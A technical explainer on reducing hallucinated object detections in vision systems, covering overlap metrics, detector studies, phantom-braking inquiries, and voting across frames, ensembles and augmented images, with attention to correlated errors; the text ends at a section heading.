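# Reducing hallucinated object detections through consistency checks and temporal voting

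## What a hallucinated detection is and what it costs

In computer vision, an object detector takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of objects, such as cars and pedestrians, each with a rectangle marking its location and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, robots and factory inspection lines act on these lists. Chatbots that accept photographs do a looser version of the same job by describing objects in prose.

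A hallucinated detection is an object that the detector reports but that isn't in the scene, such as a car in an empty lane. Engineers try to remove these false detections by having the system check each detection before acting on it. The check may compare several predictions for the same image, successive frames, or different sensors, or it may test whether the reported object is consistent with the laws of geometry and motion. How well these checks work depends on where the false detections come from.

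### From camera frame to brake pedal

For each frame from a camera behind a car's windscreen, for example, a neural network computes a grid of features, which are numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. It then proposes candidate boxes of many sizes at many positions on the grid, typically tens of thousands per frame. The network scores each box for every class it can detect, such as car, pedestrian or bicycle, and the highest score becomes the box's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. Among boxes with a confidence score of 0.9, the share that are correct may be well above or below 90%, so the score often can't be read as a probability.

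Nearly all candidates land on tarmac or sky and score close to zero. A real car, though, collects a whole cluster of high-scoring boxes, each a few pixels off from the next. To reduce the cluster to one box, many detectors use non-maximum suppression. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, moves on to the highest-scoring box that remains, and repeats until it has dealt with them all. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover:

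IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes each measure 100 by 60 pixels and one sits 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 9,000, so their IoU is only 0.33 even though each box covers half of the other.

Non-maximum suppression only removes duplicates. A hallucinated car also gets a cluster of overlapping boxes, which the procedure reduces to one, just as it does for a real car. A threshold then discards every box whose confidence falls below a cut-off, say 0.5. The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links boxes in successive frames into tracks, each a sequence of detections that the system attributes to one object. The planner uses the tracks to decide whether to hold speed, steer or brake. Before the tracker, the only evidence for a detection is one network's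 output on one frame, because suppression and thresholding only filter that output.

### Counting errors in one scene

To score a detector, a person first draws the true boxes by hand. Suppose the detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. A reported box is a true positive if it has the same class as a true box and overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. Any other reported box is a false positive. A real object without a matching reported box is a false negative.

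| In the scene | Detector's output | Confidence | IoU with the true box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | car | 0.96 | 0.85 | true positive |
| Car B | car | 0.91 | 0.78 | true positive |
| Car C | car, box shifted by half its width | 0.74 | 0.33 | false positive; car C is a false negative |
| Cyclist | pedestrian | 0.66 | 0.80 | false positive; the cyclist is a false negative |
| Shadow on an empty lane | car | 0.58 | none | false positive |
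| Pedestrian | pedestrian, below the cut-off | 0.41 | 0.70 | false negative |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4

The frame has three false positives, but only the car reported in the empty lane is a hallucinated detection. Car C's box is badly placed and the cyclist is mislabeled, but both are real objects on the road that the planner should react to. A filter that deleted those two detections would raise precision and make the vehicle more dangerous. Most published false-positive rates pool all three errors, so they need to be read with care. The boundary between a badly placed box and a hallucinated one is also a matter of convention. A box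 that barely overlaps a real car could be a badly placed detection of that car or a hallucinated second car, and error analyses often separate the two with a low cut-off, such as an IoU of 0.1.

No single confidence threshold removes the phantom car and keeps the real pedestrian, because the detector gave the shadow a higher score than the pedestrian. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the phantom and raises precision to 2 in 4, but it also removes the pedestrian, who scored 0.41. Lowering it to 0.4 to include the pedestrian brings the phantom back. Separating the two requires information that the confidence score does not contain.

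### Why a detector reports something absent

A detector learns from its training examples both what an object looks like and the context it usually appears in, such as a road under a car or a seat post under a bicycle saddle. This context usually helps the detector recognize objects, for instance when they are small or blurred, but it can also lead the detector to report an expected object that isn't there.

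Bicycles are convenient for testing hallucination because their parts are arranged in nearly the same way on every one. *Hallucination in Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) introduced DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 photographs of single bicycles, each with 22 annotated parts. The parts are labelled as intact (60.5%), absent (19.5%), occluded (14%) or damaged (6%). Annotators also drew a box at the most likely position of each absent part, so the researchers could check whether a detector reports a missing saddle where a saddle would normally be.

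Kayhan and colleagues trained three popular detectors, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv3, on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the intact and damaged parts, and ran them on the other 2,000. Faster R-CNN first selects promising regions and then classifies them, while the other two do both in one pass. The researchers then counted how many missing parts each detector reported as present, first in any position, then only where the detection overlapped the part's expected location to some degree.

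| Detector | Present parts found (IoU 0.5) | Missing parts reported, any position | Missing parts reported, IoU 0.1 | Missing parts reported, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 79% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | 77% | 64% | about 20% |

In these figures, "missing" covers occluded parts as well as absent ones. An occluded part may still be partly visible, so a detector that boxes a half-covered saddle has not hallucinated. Occluded parts make up about 42% of the missing ones. Even if RetinaNet reported every one of them, it must also have reported nearly two thirds of the truly absent parts to reach 79% overall. The same calculation gives about 60% for YOLOv3, so both detectors hallucinated on a large scale. It gives no minimum for Faster R-CNN, whose 32% could consist entirely of occluded parts. It also gives no minimum for any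 of the three detectors at an IoU of 0.5, where the evidence for accurately placed hallucinations is mainly example photographs, which show, among other cases, an absent front wheel that both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet boxed.

Kayhan and colleagues also don't state a minimum confidence score for the detections they counted, and detectors commonly output boxes with very low scores. The shares might be much smaller with a working threshold of 0.5.

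Kayhan and colleagues suspect that learned context causes the hallucinations. When they drew the average position and size of each part, the outline of a bicycle appeared, so a detector could learn where parts belong without learning much about what they look like. They did not run an experiment that would isolate this cause, such as moving parts to unusual places, and they left the study of context to future work. One of their comparisons does show that drawing boxes does not by itself protect against hallucination. A network they trained only to list the parts in a photograph, without positions, reported 32% of the missing parts and 91% of the present ones, which is almost identical to Faster R-CNN and far better than the other two detectors.

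The usual benchmark score hid these differences. That score, mean average precision, summarises precision across all levels of recall and then averages over the classes, and false reports with low confidence barely affect it. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet score about the same on it, although one reported 28% of the missing parts near their expected places and the other 62%. Kayhan and colleagues therefore proposed a score of their own for inspection work, where a missing part that passes as present can end up with a customer, while a present part that the detector overlooks only costs a person a second look:

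F = (1 + β²) · P · (1 − M) / (β² · (1 − M) + P)

Here P is the recall of present parts, M is the recall of missing parts, and β = 0.1 means that a hallucinated part counts ten times as much as an overlooked one. Faster R-CNN scores 0.72, RetinaNet 0.38 and YOLOv3 0.36. With β this small, F is practically equal to 1 − M. A detector that found only one in ten present parts and never reported a missing one would score 0.92, higher than all three. Such a detector might be acceptable on an inspection line with plenty of staff, but not in a car, where no human checks for pedestrians the detector overlooks. Any measure of a filter's success on the road therefore has to count the real objects it removes.

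Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can hallucinate an object because the preceding words make it likely. After "a chest of drawers with a", "mirror" is a likely continuation whether or not the photograph shows one. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) recorded this mistake in a captioning model and found that about 10% of captions from the leading models of the time named at least one object that wasn't in the image. (This includes objects that were present but wrongly named, so part of the 10% is misclassification.) The paper also tested the effect of training captioning models further with rewards for resembling human captions. On photographs with object types outside its captioning examples, one version of the model VinVL improved on the standard quality score from 83.1 to 87.5, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated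 object rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. These rates are for models from 2022 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The incentive is more general, because rewarding a model for writing as people usually do also rewards it for mentioning the objects they usually mention.

Other hallucinated detections start from something the camera did record. A poster of a pedestrian on the side of a bus has the shape and texture of a pedestrian, and a shop window can reflect a car that is really behind the camera. Shadows can also mislead a detector because a dark strip on the road is one cue that a vehicle is there, and early vehicle detectors searched for it explicitly. Reflections also affect radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light. A signal that bounces off a metal barrier or a glass front can make an object appear behind that surface. Posters and barriers stay in place,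 so the hallucinated detections they cause are likely to recur in successive frames, which makes them persistent false positives.

Most detectors choose from a fixed list of classes, so they can't correctly label an object that isn't on it. If the list lacks horse-drawn carriages, the detector can only label one as some other class or as background. Labeling it a car is strictly a misclassification, because something large really is there. Unfamiliar surroundings can also raise the rate of invented objects. Dai and colleagues found that VinVL without the extra rewards included a hallucinated object in 10.0% of captions for familiar kinds of image and 21.2% for unfamiliar ones. For BLIP, which had far more training data, the rate rose only from 8.8% to 10.5%. The comparison is rough because the two test sets used different lists of object categories, but broad training does seem to narrow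 the gap.

Finally, a hallucinated detection can come from an injection attack, in which someone deliberately manipulates sensor input to make an absent object appear. The difference from accidental causes matters for every filter, because an attacker who knows which check the system applies can design the false object to pass it.

### Phantom braking

The best public record of the harm such errors may cause comes from complaints about phantom braking, the drivers' name for a car slowing sharply with nothing in its way. A hallucinated vehicle is one possible cause, but the car may also have placed a real vehicle from the next lane in its own lane or applied the wrong speed limit, and the driver cannot tell which. Complaint figures therefore show the harm from braking for no visible reason, but they do not count hallucinated detections.

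The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Tesla on 16 February 2022 over slowdowns with adaptive cruise control engaged, including under Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. Complaints had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 on that day. The inquiry covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, but not automatic emergency braking, which is a separate function. By the time the regulator closed the case on 29 June 2026, the count, excluding duplicates, was 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records.

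NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and the agency identified no collisions. The lack of collisions is less surprising given the size of these slowdowns. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds decelerates at about a third of the acceleration of gravity, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. A following driver who does not react loses about 7 metres of the gap in those two seconds and another 7 each second after that. At 70 mph a two-second gap is more than 60 metres, so the margin is comfortable unless the car behind is following very closely.

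Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 that changed the programming behind these slowdowns. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first months of 2026. The updates may well explain much of the decline, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm it. NHTSA noted that complaints had surged around publicity, such as the opening of the inquiry, so the count reflects public attention as well as braking. Owners may also have grown used to the behaviour and stopped reporting it.

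The record contains two hints about the cause. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows on the road. Tesla's data also partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which would be consistent with a system that no longer had radar to check its camera detections. NHTSA did not establish either as the technical cause. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

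Honda's record is worse. The complaints concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when it calculates that a crash is close. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), with 278 complaints, including six crashes. It covered an estimated 1.73 million Accord and CR-V cars. The agency upgraded the inquiry in April 2024 and extended it to newer model years, for a total of almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints itself. Across all sources, it counted 47 vehicles with a crash and 93 with an injury incident that may relate to the alleged defect. At the same rate of crashes per car, the Tesla fleet would have had about 11. The comparison is crude, since the fleets differ in age and the owners in their readiness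 to complain, but the size of the Tesla fleet alone does not explain its count of zero crashes.

A smaller inquiry covers 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. In both inquiries, Honda said that some customers may have misunderstood the system and its limits. Many owners told the regulator that dealers could not reproduce the event or had called it normal operation. Neither response identifies a cause. Honda's system uses both radar and cameras, according to CBT News, so a second type of sensor did not by itself prevent the complaints.

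Both Honda inquiries appear to be unresolved. In December 2025 a consumer site's page on the smaller one, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, listed it as pending, with no recall, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing document for either since. On 24 July 2026 Honda told dealers about new braking software for certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, because programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration (Blank, 2026, *Product Update*). Honda classed the change as a product update. It leaves out the 2021–2022 Accords and 2020–2022 CR-Vs, which the inquiry also covers. The accompanying service bulletin, Honda's *Product Update* (2026), at first referred to an identified condition in the collision braking system. A week later Honda reissued the bulletin without that sentence and gave the purpose as enhancing the driver's experience by changing the circumstances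 in which the car slows, or how much it slows. The revised bulletin has no figures on whether the cars still brake as early and as hard for real obstacles.

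## How much a vote removes, and what correlated errors do to it

A system can check a detection by looking again, using the next frame, a second detector or an altered copy of the same image. Under an M-of-N rule, it accepts only objects detected in at least M of N looks. If errors are independent across looks, a short calculation gives the share of hallucinated detections that the rule removes. In practice, looks tend to share some errors, and the calculation then overstates the benefit, sometimes many times over.

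### The calculation for independent looks

Take one location in the scene and suppose that every look reports an object there with probability p, whatever the other looks report. Independent probabilities multiply, so a particular sequence of i detections and N − i misses has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ. The i detections can fall among the N looks in C(N, i) = N! / (i! (N − i)!) ways. Adding up every count that passes, from M to N, gives the chance of acceptance:

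P(accept) = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from M to N

At an empty location p is the false-alarm rate per look, and at a real object it is the detection rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a detection rate of 0.9 and a 3-of-5 rule:

false acceptance = 10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

true acceptance = 10 · 0.9³ · 0.1² + 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

In a frame with 1,000 empty locations, a single look produces 50 false reports on average, while the 3-of-5 vote produces about one. The vote also reduces the share of real objects missed from 10% to just under 1%. It requires four more looks, which take either computing power or time.

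Changing M trades one error for the other:

| Looks that must agree, out of 5 | False acceptance | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.99999 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.919 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.590 |

Requiring four votes instead of three cuts the false acceptance rate by a further factor of almost 40, but it raises the share of real objects lost from 1% to 8%.

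### When the same error repeats

Now suppose that 1% of the empty locations contain something, such as a poster or a reflection, that triggers the detector on every look. To keep the average false-alarm rate at 0.05, the other 99% must fire at a rate of (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.0404. A test on single images would show no difference from before. At the ordinary locations, the 3-of-5 rule accepts a false object with probability 0.00062, so overall:

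false acceptance = 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.00062 ≈ 0.0106

That is about nine times the figure for independent looks, and persistent false positives make up 94% of it. The 1,000 empty locations now yield about 11 accepted phantoms instead of one.

Because 1% of empty locations produce a false detection in every look, no M-of-N rule can bring false acceptance below 0.01. Requiring all five looks to agree lowers it only from 0.0106 to 0.0100, while true acceptance drops to 0.59. More looks don't help either. A 6-of-11 rule accepts about 10,000 false objects per million empty locations, compared with about six if errors were independent.

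Misses can also repeat across frames. If the detector never finds 5% of real objects but its average detection rate is still 0.9, the 3-of-5 rule accepts 94.9% of real objects, compared with 99.1% if misses were independent.

### The jury theorem and its missing premise

The mathematics of such votes goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that decide by majority. If jurors err independently and each is right with the same probability p, where p is above one half, then a larger jury (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

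Adding two jurors to an odd-sized jury can change the verdict only if the existing jury was split by a single vote. The new jurors then correct a wrong verdict if both are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong. The correction is p / (1 − p) times as likely as the reverse, so the larger jury does better whenever p exceeds one half. If p is below one half, each extra pair makes the jury worse. Additional looks at a poster that fools the detector most of the time therefore make the wrong verdict more likely.

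The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never meet may still not be independent, because they may have heard the same misleading witness. It also gives a version of the theorem in which jurors are independent only once such shared circumstances are fixed, and in which some circumstances mislead most of them. The accuracy of a very large jury then levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. By the same reasoning, the error in the poster example can't fall below 1%, because the circumstances favour the truth at 99% of empty locations.

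### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious circumstance detectors share is their input. Five detectors that receive the same photograph may all mistake the same reflection in a shop window for an object. Successive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene from nearly the same viewpoint, so errors can also repeat across frames, depending on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts two causes of badly placed detections. Errors due to rain can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, while errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car recur because the surface stays the same. Adding a different type of sensor can remove this correlation when the cause affects only cameras.

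Training data is another common cause. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared sixteen image classifiers with human observers on distorted pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. They asked whether two classifiers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

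Agreement here is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, so κ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The classifiers' errors were more alike than the humans' errors, even across different architectures. All sixteen classifiers were trained on the same photo collection, ImageNet. A follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), found that one network trained on two very different datasets shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on ImageNet. The suggested explanation, still a hypothesis, is that any sufficiently flexible network picks up the same shortcuts from the same data. This would fit the detectors that learned where a bicycle saddle belongs and reported one there when it was missing. Changing the architecture but keeping the training set may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

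### Measuring how far errors overlap

With labelled test data, one can count how often two detectors are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this joint error rate in terms of the two individual rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model errs on 10% of cases and another on 5%, both err on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent. That joint error rate can be as high as 5%, ten times the independent rate, if the first model makes every mistake the second makes. The individual error rates therefore don't determine how often both models will be wrong. A study of hallucinated detections should count joint errors only at empty locations, because agreement on real cars doesn't show how often both models detect the same nonexistent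 object.

In the poster example, two looks both give a false detection at 1.16% of empty locations, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation is only 0.19, but it raised false acceptance ninefold.

However, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine the outcome of a larger vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier voting theory, that juries with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy. If false-alarm rates vary smoothly from place to place (following a beta distribution) instead of being 1 at some locations and 0.04 at the rest, with the same average and the same correlation of 0.19, the 3-of-5 rule accepts false alarms at a rate of 0.019, almost twice as high as before. More looks keep lowering this rate for longer than before, but only to about 0.007, the share of locations that fire more than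 half the time. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for jurors whose shared accuracy varies in this way. Where the data allow it, testing the whole vote is safer than predicting its result from pairs.

The most direct measurement for object detectors comes from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They drove a simulated car through a virtual town and ran several detectors on its camera images. They also ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from five cameras mounted side by side. For each combination they report the share of objects that all versions got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. For a pair, these two shares add up to the sum of the individual error rates, which is enough to put an upper limit on the overlap expected from independent errors and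 a lower limit on the correlation:

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent, at most | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, same image | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, same image | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD, same image | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Moving the camera by 30 cm reduced shared errors about as little as switching to a closely related model. Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors, but even the best pair shared nearly twice as many as independent detectors would. Detection still failed from all five cameras for 9.7% of objects, compared with 4.4% for five different detectors on one camera.

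These shares pool missed, misplaced and invented objects, so the correlation for hallucinated detections alone could be higher or lower. They also come from a simulator, which is another reason for caution. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches with Generalized-Mean Consensus of Machine-Learning Ensembles* (2026) describes a search for galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. Extra models soon stopped reducing false positives on simulated images, because their predictions were so similar, but they did help on real images, where the errors were more varied. Voting might likewise work better on real streets than in Nagao and Machida's virtual town, though the astronomical result may not carry over.

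Larger studies exist for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others to any model. The measure also counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't serve as ρ in the formula above. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a vote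 among them may remove a smaller share of those errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. If k voters have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately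 included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The result is similar for vision-language models. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 of them on roughly 20,000 questions about photographs. Results correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families, and the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

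### Why a tracker's search region matters

The binomial formula has another weakness when the looks are successive frames. Objects move, so a tracker predicts where each one will appear next and counts any detection inside a region around that point, called a gate. As Orguner, in *Target Tracking*, illustrates, an M-of-N rule treats a smooth path and an erratic one alike as long as the detections fall inside the gate. (Trackers that score how well each detection fits the prediction avoid this.)

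A gate often covers many cells, the smallest areas the sensor can tell apart, and a false alarm in any of them counts as a hit. If each of g cells has a false-alarm rate p, the rate for the whole gate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ. The gate widens after a miss because the prediction becomes less certain. In a car-radar example in MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic*, the gate covers 1 cell immediately after a detection, 51 cells after one miss and 124 after two. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cell becomes 0.05 for the 51-cell gate and 0.12 for the 124-cell gate.

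The formula raises these rates to the third power, which widens the gap between them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a rate of 0.001 gives one false acceptance in 100 million, and a rate of 0.05 gives one in about 860. A real gate shrinks again after each hit, so the actual false-acceptance rate lies between these two results and depends on the order of hits and misses, which the binomial formula ignores. MathWorks calls the formula's results "overly optimistic" for this reason and uses an algorithm that tracks the gate through each possible sequence of hits and misses.

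With that algorithm, the company compared three rules for a radar with 100,000 cells, ten real targets and one false alarm per million cells. To track a real target with a probability of at least 0.9, a 2-of-4 rule needs a detection rate of 0.55 per look, a 3-of-4 rule needs 0.81 and a 4-of-4 rule needs 0.97. The expected number of false tracks is 18 under the 2-of-4 rule and about one under each of the other two. These figures assume that false alarms are independent from look to look, so a metal barrier that returns the same ghost on every sweep would add false tracks under all three rules.

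## Voting across several predictions for one image

In sample voting, a system makes several predictions for one image and keeps only the objects that appear in enough of them. It does not have to wait for another frame, and because nothing in the scene moves between predictions, their boxes are easier to match than boxes from successive frames. But every prediction uses the same image, so whatever misled the detector in one can mislead it in the others.

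### Where the extra predictions come from

The most direct way to get several predictions for one image is to use an ensemble, a set of separately trained detectors. The detectors may differ in design, training data or only the random numbers used to start training. In Nagao and Machida's simulated town, detectors with different designs shared fewer errors than similar detectors did, so voting across a varied ensemble should remove more false detections.

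A single network can also produce varied predictions. Many networks use dropout during training, which switches off random units at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout once training ends. Dropout sampling keeps it on, so each pass over the image uses a slightly different network and gives slightly different boxes and scores.

In test-time augmentation, the system mirrors, crops, enlarges, brightens or blurs the image, or adds noise to it, and runs the same detector on each altered copy. This requires no second model and no access to the network's internals. A real car should still look like a car in a mirror image, but a chance pattern that scored just above the detection threshold may now score below it.

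### From five lists of boxes to one

The predictions arrive as separate lists, so the system has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, by Casado-García and Heras, describes a procedure that works with any detector because it uses only the boxes, classes and confidence scores. Suppose a system runs one detector on five versions of a photograph that is 1,000 pixels wide. Suppose also that all the boxes have the same top and bottom edges, so only the left and right edges matter.

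| Version | Edges as reported | Edges in the original image | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400–500 | 400–500 | car | 0.9 |
| Mirrored | 496–596 | 404–504 | car | 0.8 |
| Brightened | 398–498 | 398–498 | car | 0.9 |
| Blurred | 410–510 | 410–510 | car | 0.6 |
| Enlarged twofold | 804–1,004 | 402–502 | car | 0.8 |
| Blurred (stray box) | 700–780 | 700–780 | car | 0.7 |

The system first maps every box back to the original image. For a box of width w in a mirrored copy of width W, the left edge moves from x to W − x − w, here 1,000 − 496 − 100 = 404. Boxes from the enlarged copy shrink by half, and boxes from the brightened and blurred copies stay where they are.

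It then groups boxes that have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. The two car boxes furthest apart, 398–498 and 410–510, have an IoU of 88/112 ≈ 0.79, so all five form one group. The stray box overlaps none of them and forms its own group. The car gets five votes and the stray box gets one, so a majority rule keeps the car and deletes the stray box, even though the stray box scored higher than the car on the blurred copy.

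Casado-García and Heras finish by applying non-maximum suppression to each surviving group. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, merge the boxes instead. For a group of T boxes from N predictions, with confidences Cᵢ and edge positions Xᵢ:

merged edge = Σ CᵢXᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

merged confidence = (Σ Cᵢ / T) · min(T, N) / N

The car's left edge becomes 1,609 / 4.0 ≈ 402, and its confidence is the average, 0.80, multiplied by 5/5. The stray box's confidence drops from 0.7 to 0.7 · 1/5 = 0.14. Weighted box fusion only lowers the scores of boxes found in few copies, and a threshold then removes the low-scoring ones. A distant pedestrian whom the detector finds in only two of the five copies, at 0.6 each time, would score 0.24 and be removed along with the stray box. A poster of a pedestrian that scores 0.8 in all five copies would keep that score.

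### How many votes to require

Casado-García and Heras compare three rules. The affirmative rule accepts any group with at least one vote, the consensus rule requires more than half of the predictions to agree, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. (Some tools let the user set the number directly, such as Roboflow's *Detections Consensus*.) They tested the rules on a detector of stomata, the pores in plant leaves, using 450 microscope images and nine altered copies of each: three with changed colours or blur, three flips and three rotations. Their counts give the following precision and recall:

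| Rule | False positives | Real pores found (of 17,839) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 2,341 | 16,600 | 87.6% | 93.1% |
| Affirmative | 3,600 | 17,003 | 82.5% | 95.3% |
| Consensus | 1,551 | 16,509 | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| Unanimous | 589 | 12,272 | 95.4% | 68.8% |
| Consensus, colour changes and blur only | 1,324 | 16,502 | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The consensus rule removed 790 false positives and lost 91 real pores, a ratio of almost nine to one. The unanimous rule removed 1,752 false positives but lost 4,328 real pores, and it still left a quarter as many false positives as the detector reported without a vote. If each false pore had an independent 50% chance of appearing in each copy, only about one in 500 would appear in all nine. Most of the remaining false positives must therefore be errors that the detector repeats across copies, although some may be badly placed boxes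 on real pores.

Voting across only the colour-changed and blurred copies removed more false positives than using all nine alterations, and voting across only the rotated copies removed the fewest.

The unanimous rule also discards any detection that the weakest detector in an ensemble fails to make. In a test on finding tables in documents, Casado-García and Heras combined three detectors and measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best detector alone scored 0.85 and the worst 0.58. Combining all three scored 0.88 under the consensus rule and 0.40 under the unanimous rule.

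On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the affirmative rule scored highest. Combining three detectors under this rule gave a mean average precision of 77.5%, compared with 71% under the consensus rule, 61% under the unanimous rule and 69.8% for the best single detector. Casado-García and Heras explain that these detectors missed many objects and reported few false ones, so pooling all their detections helped. But low-confidence false positives barely lower mean average precision, as the bicycle detectors showed. The affirmative rule also keeps every member's false positives, so a higher score on this measure is weak evidence that an ensemble hallucinates less.

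Weighted box fusion also improves detection scores, but the published results don't show whether it reduces false detections. On COCO, another large photo benchmark, fusing two detectors raised mean average precision from 52.1% for the better one to 53.4%, while pooling their boxes with non-maximum suppression gave 52.7%. Fusing one detector's predictions for an image and its mirror copy gave 52.6%. Solovyev and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so the gains may come from better-placed boxes, newly found objects or fewer false ones. They also found that fusion needs fairly accurate inputs. When it replaced non-maximum suppression on the raw boxes of a single detector, the score fell from 49.1% to 45.3%, which they attribute to the many low-scoring wrong boxes in the raw output.

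When a detector reports nothing, its vote doesn't have to count as a full "no". Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023), in *Complementary object detection*, combined four detectors that work on the same lidar data. They converted each detector's scores into the share of detections that are correct at that score, to make them comparable. When a detector reported nothing, they used its miss rate at that distance as its score. Suppose one detector reports a car with a converted score of 0.8 and the other three report nothing. At close range, where each detector misses 5% of cars, the average is (0.8 + 3 · 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.24. At long range, where each misses 40%, it is 0.5. This is a rule of thumb, since the probability that an object exists despite a miss also depends on how common such objects are. The best of 36 variants raised average precision from 83.2% to 86.2% for cars, but only from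 84.4% to 84.6% for pedestrians.

The choice of weights for merging may matter less. *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* (Roza, 2020) found no significant improvement from weighting boxes by their estimated variance instead of their confidence.

### Objects the detector has never seen

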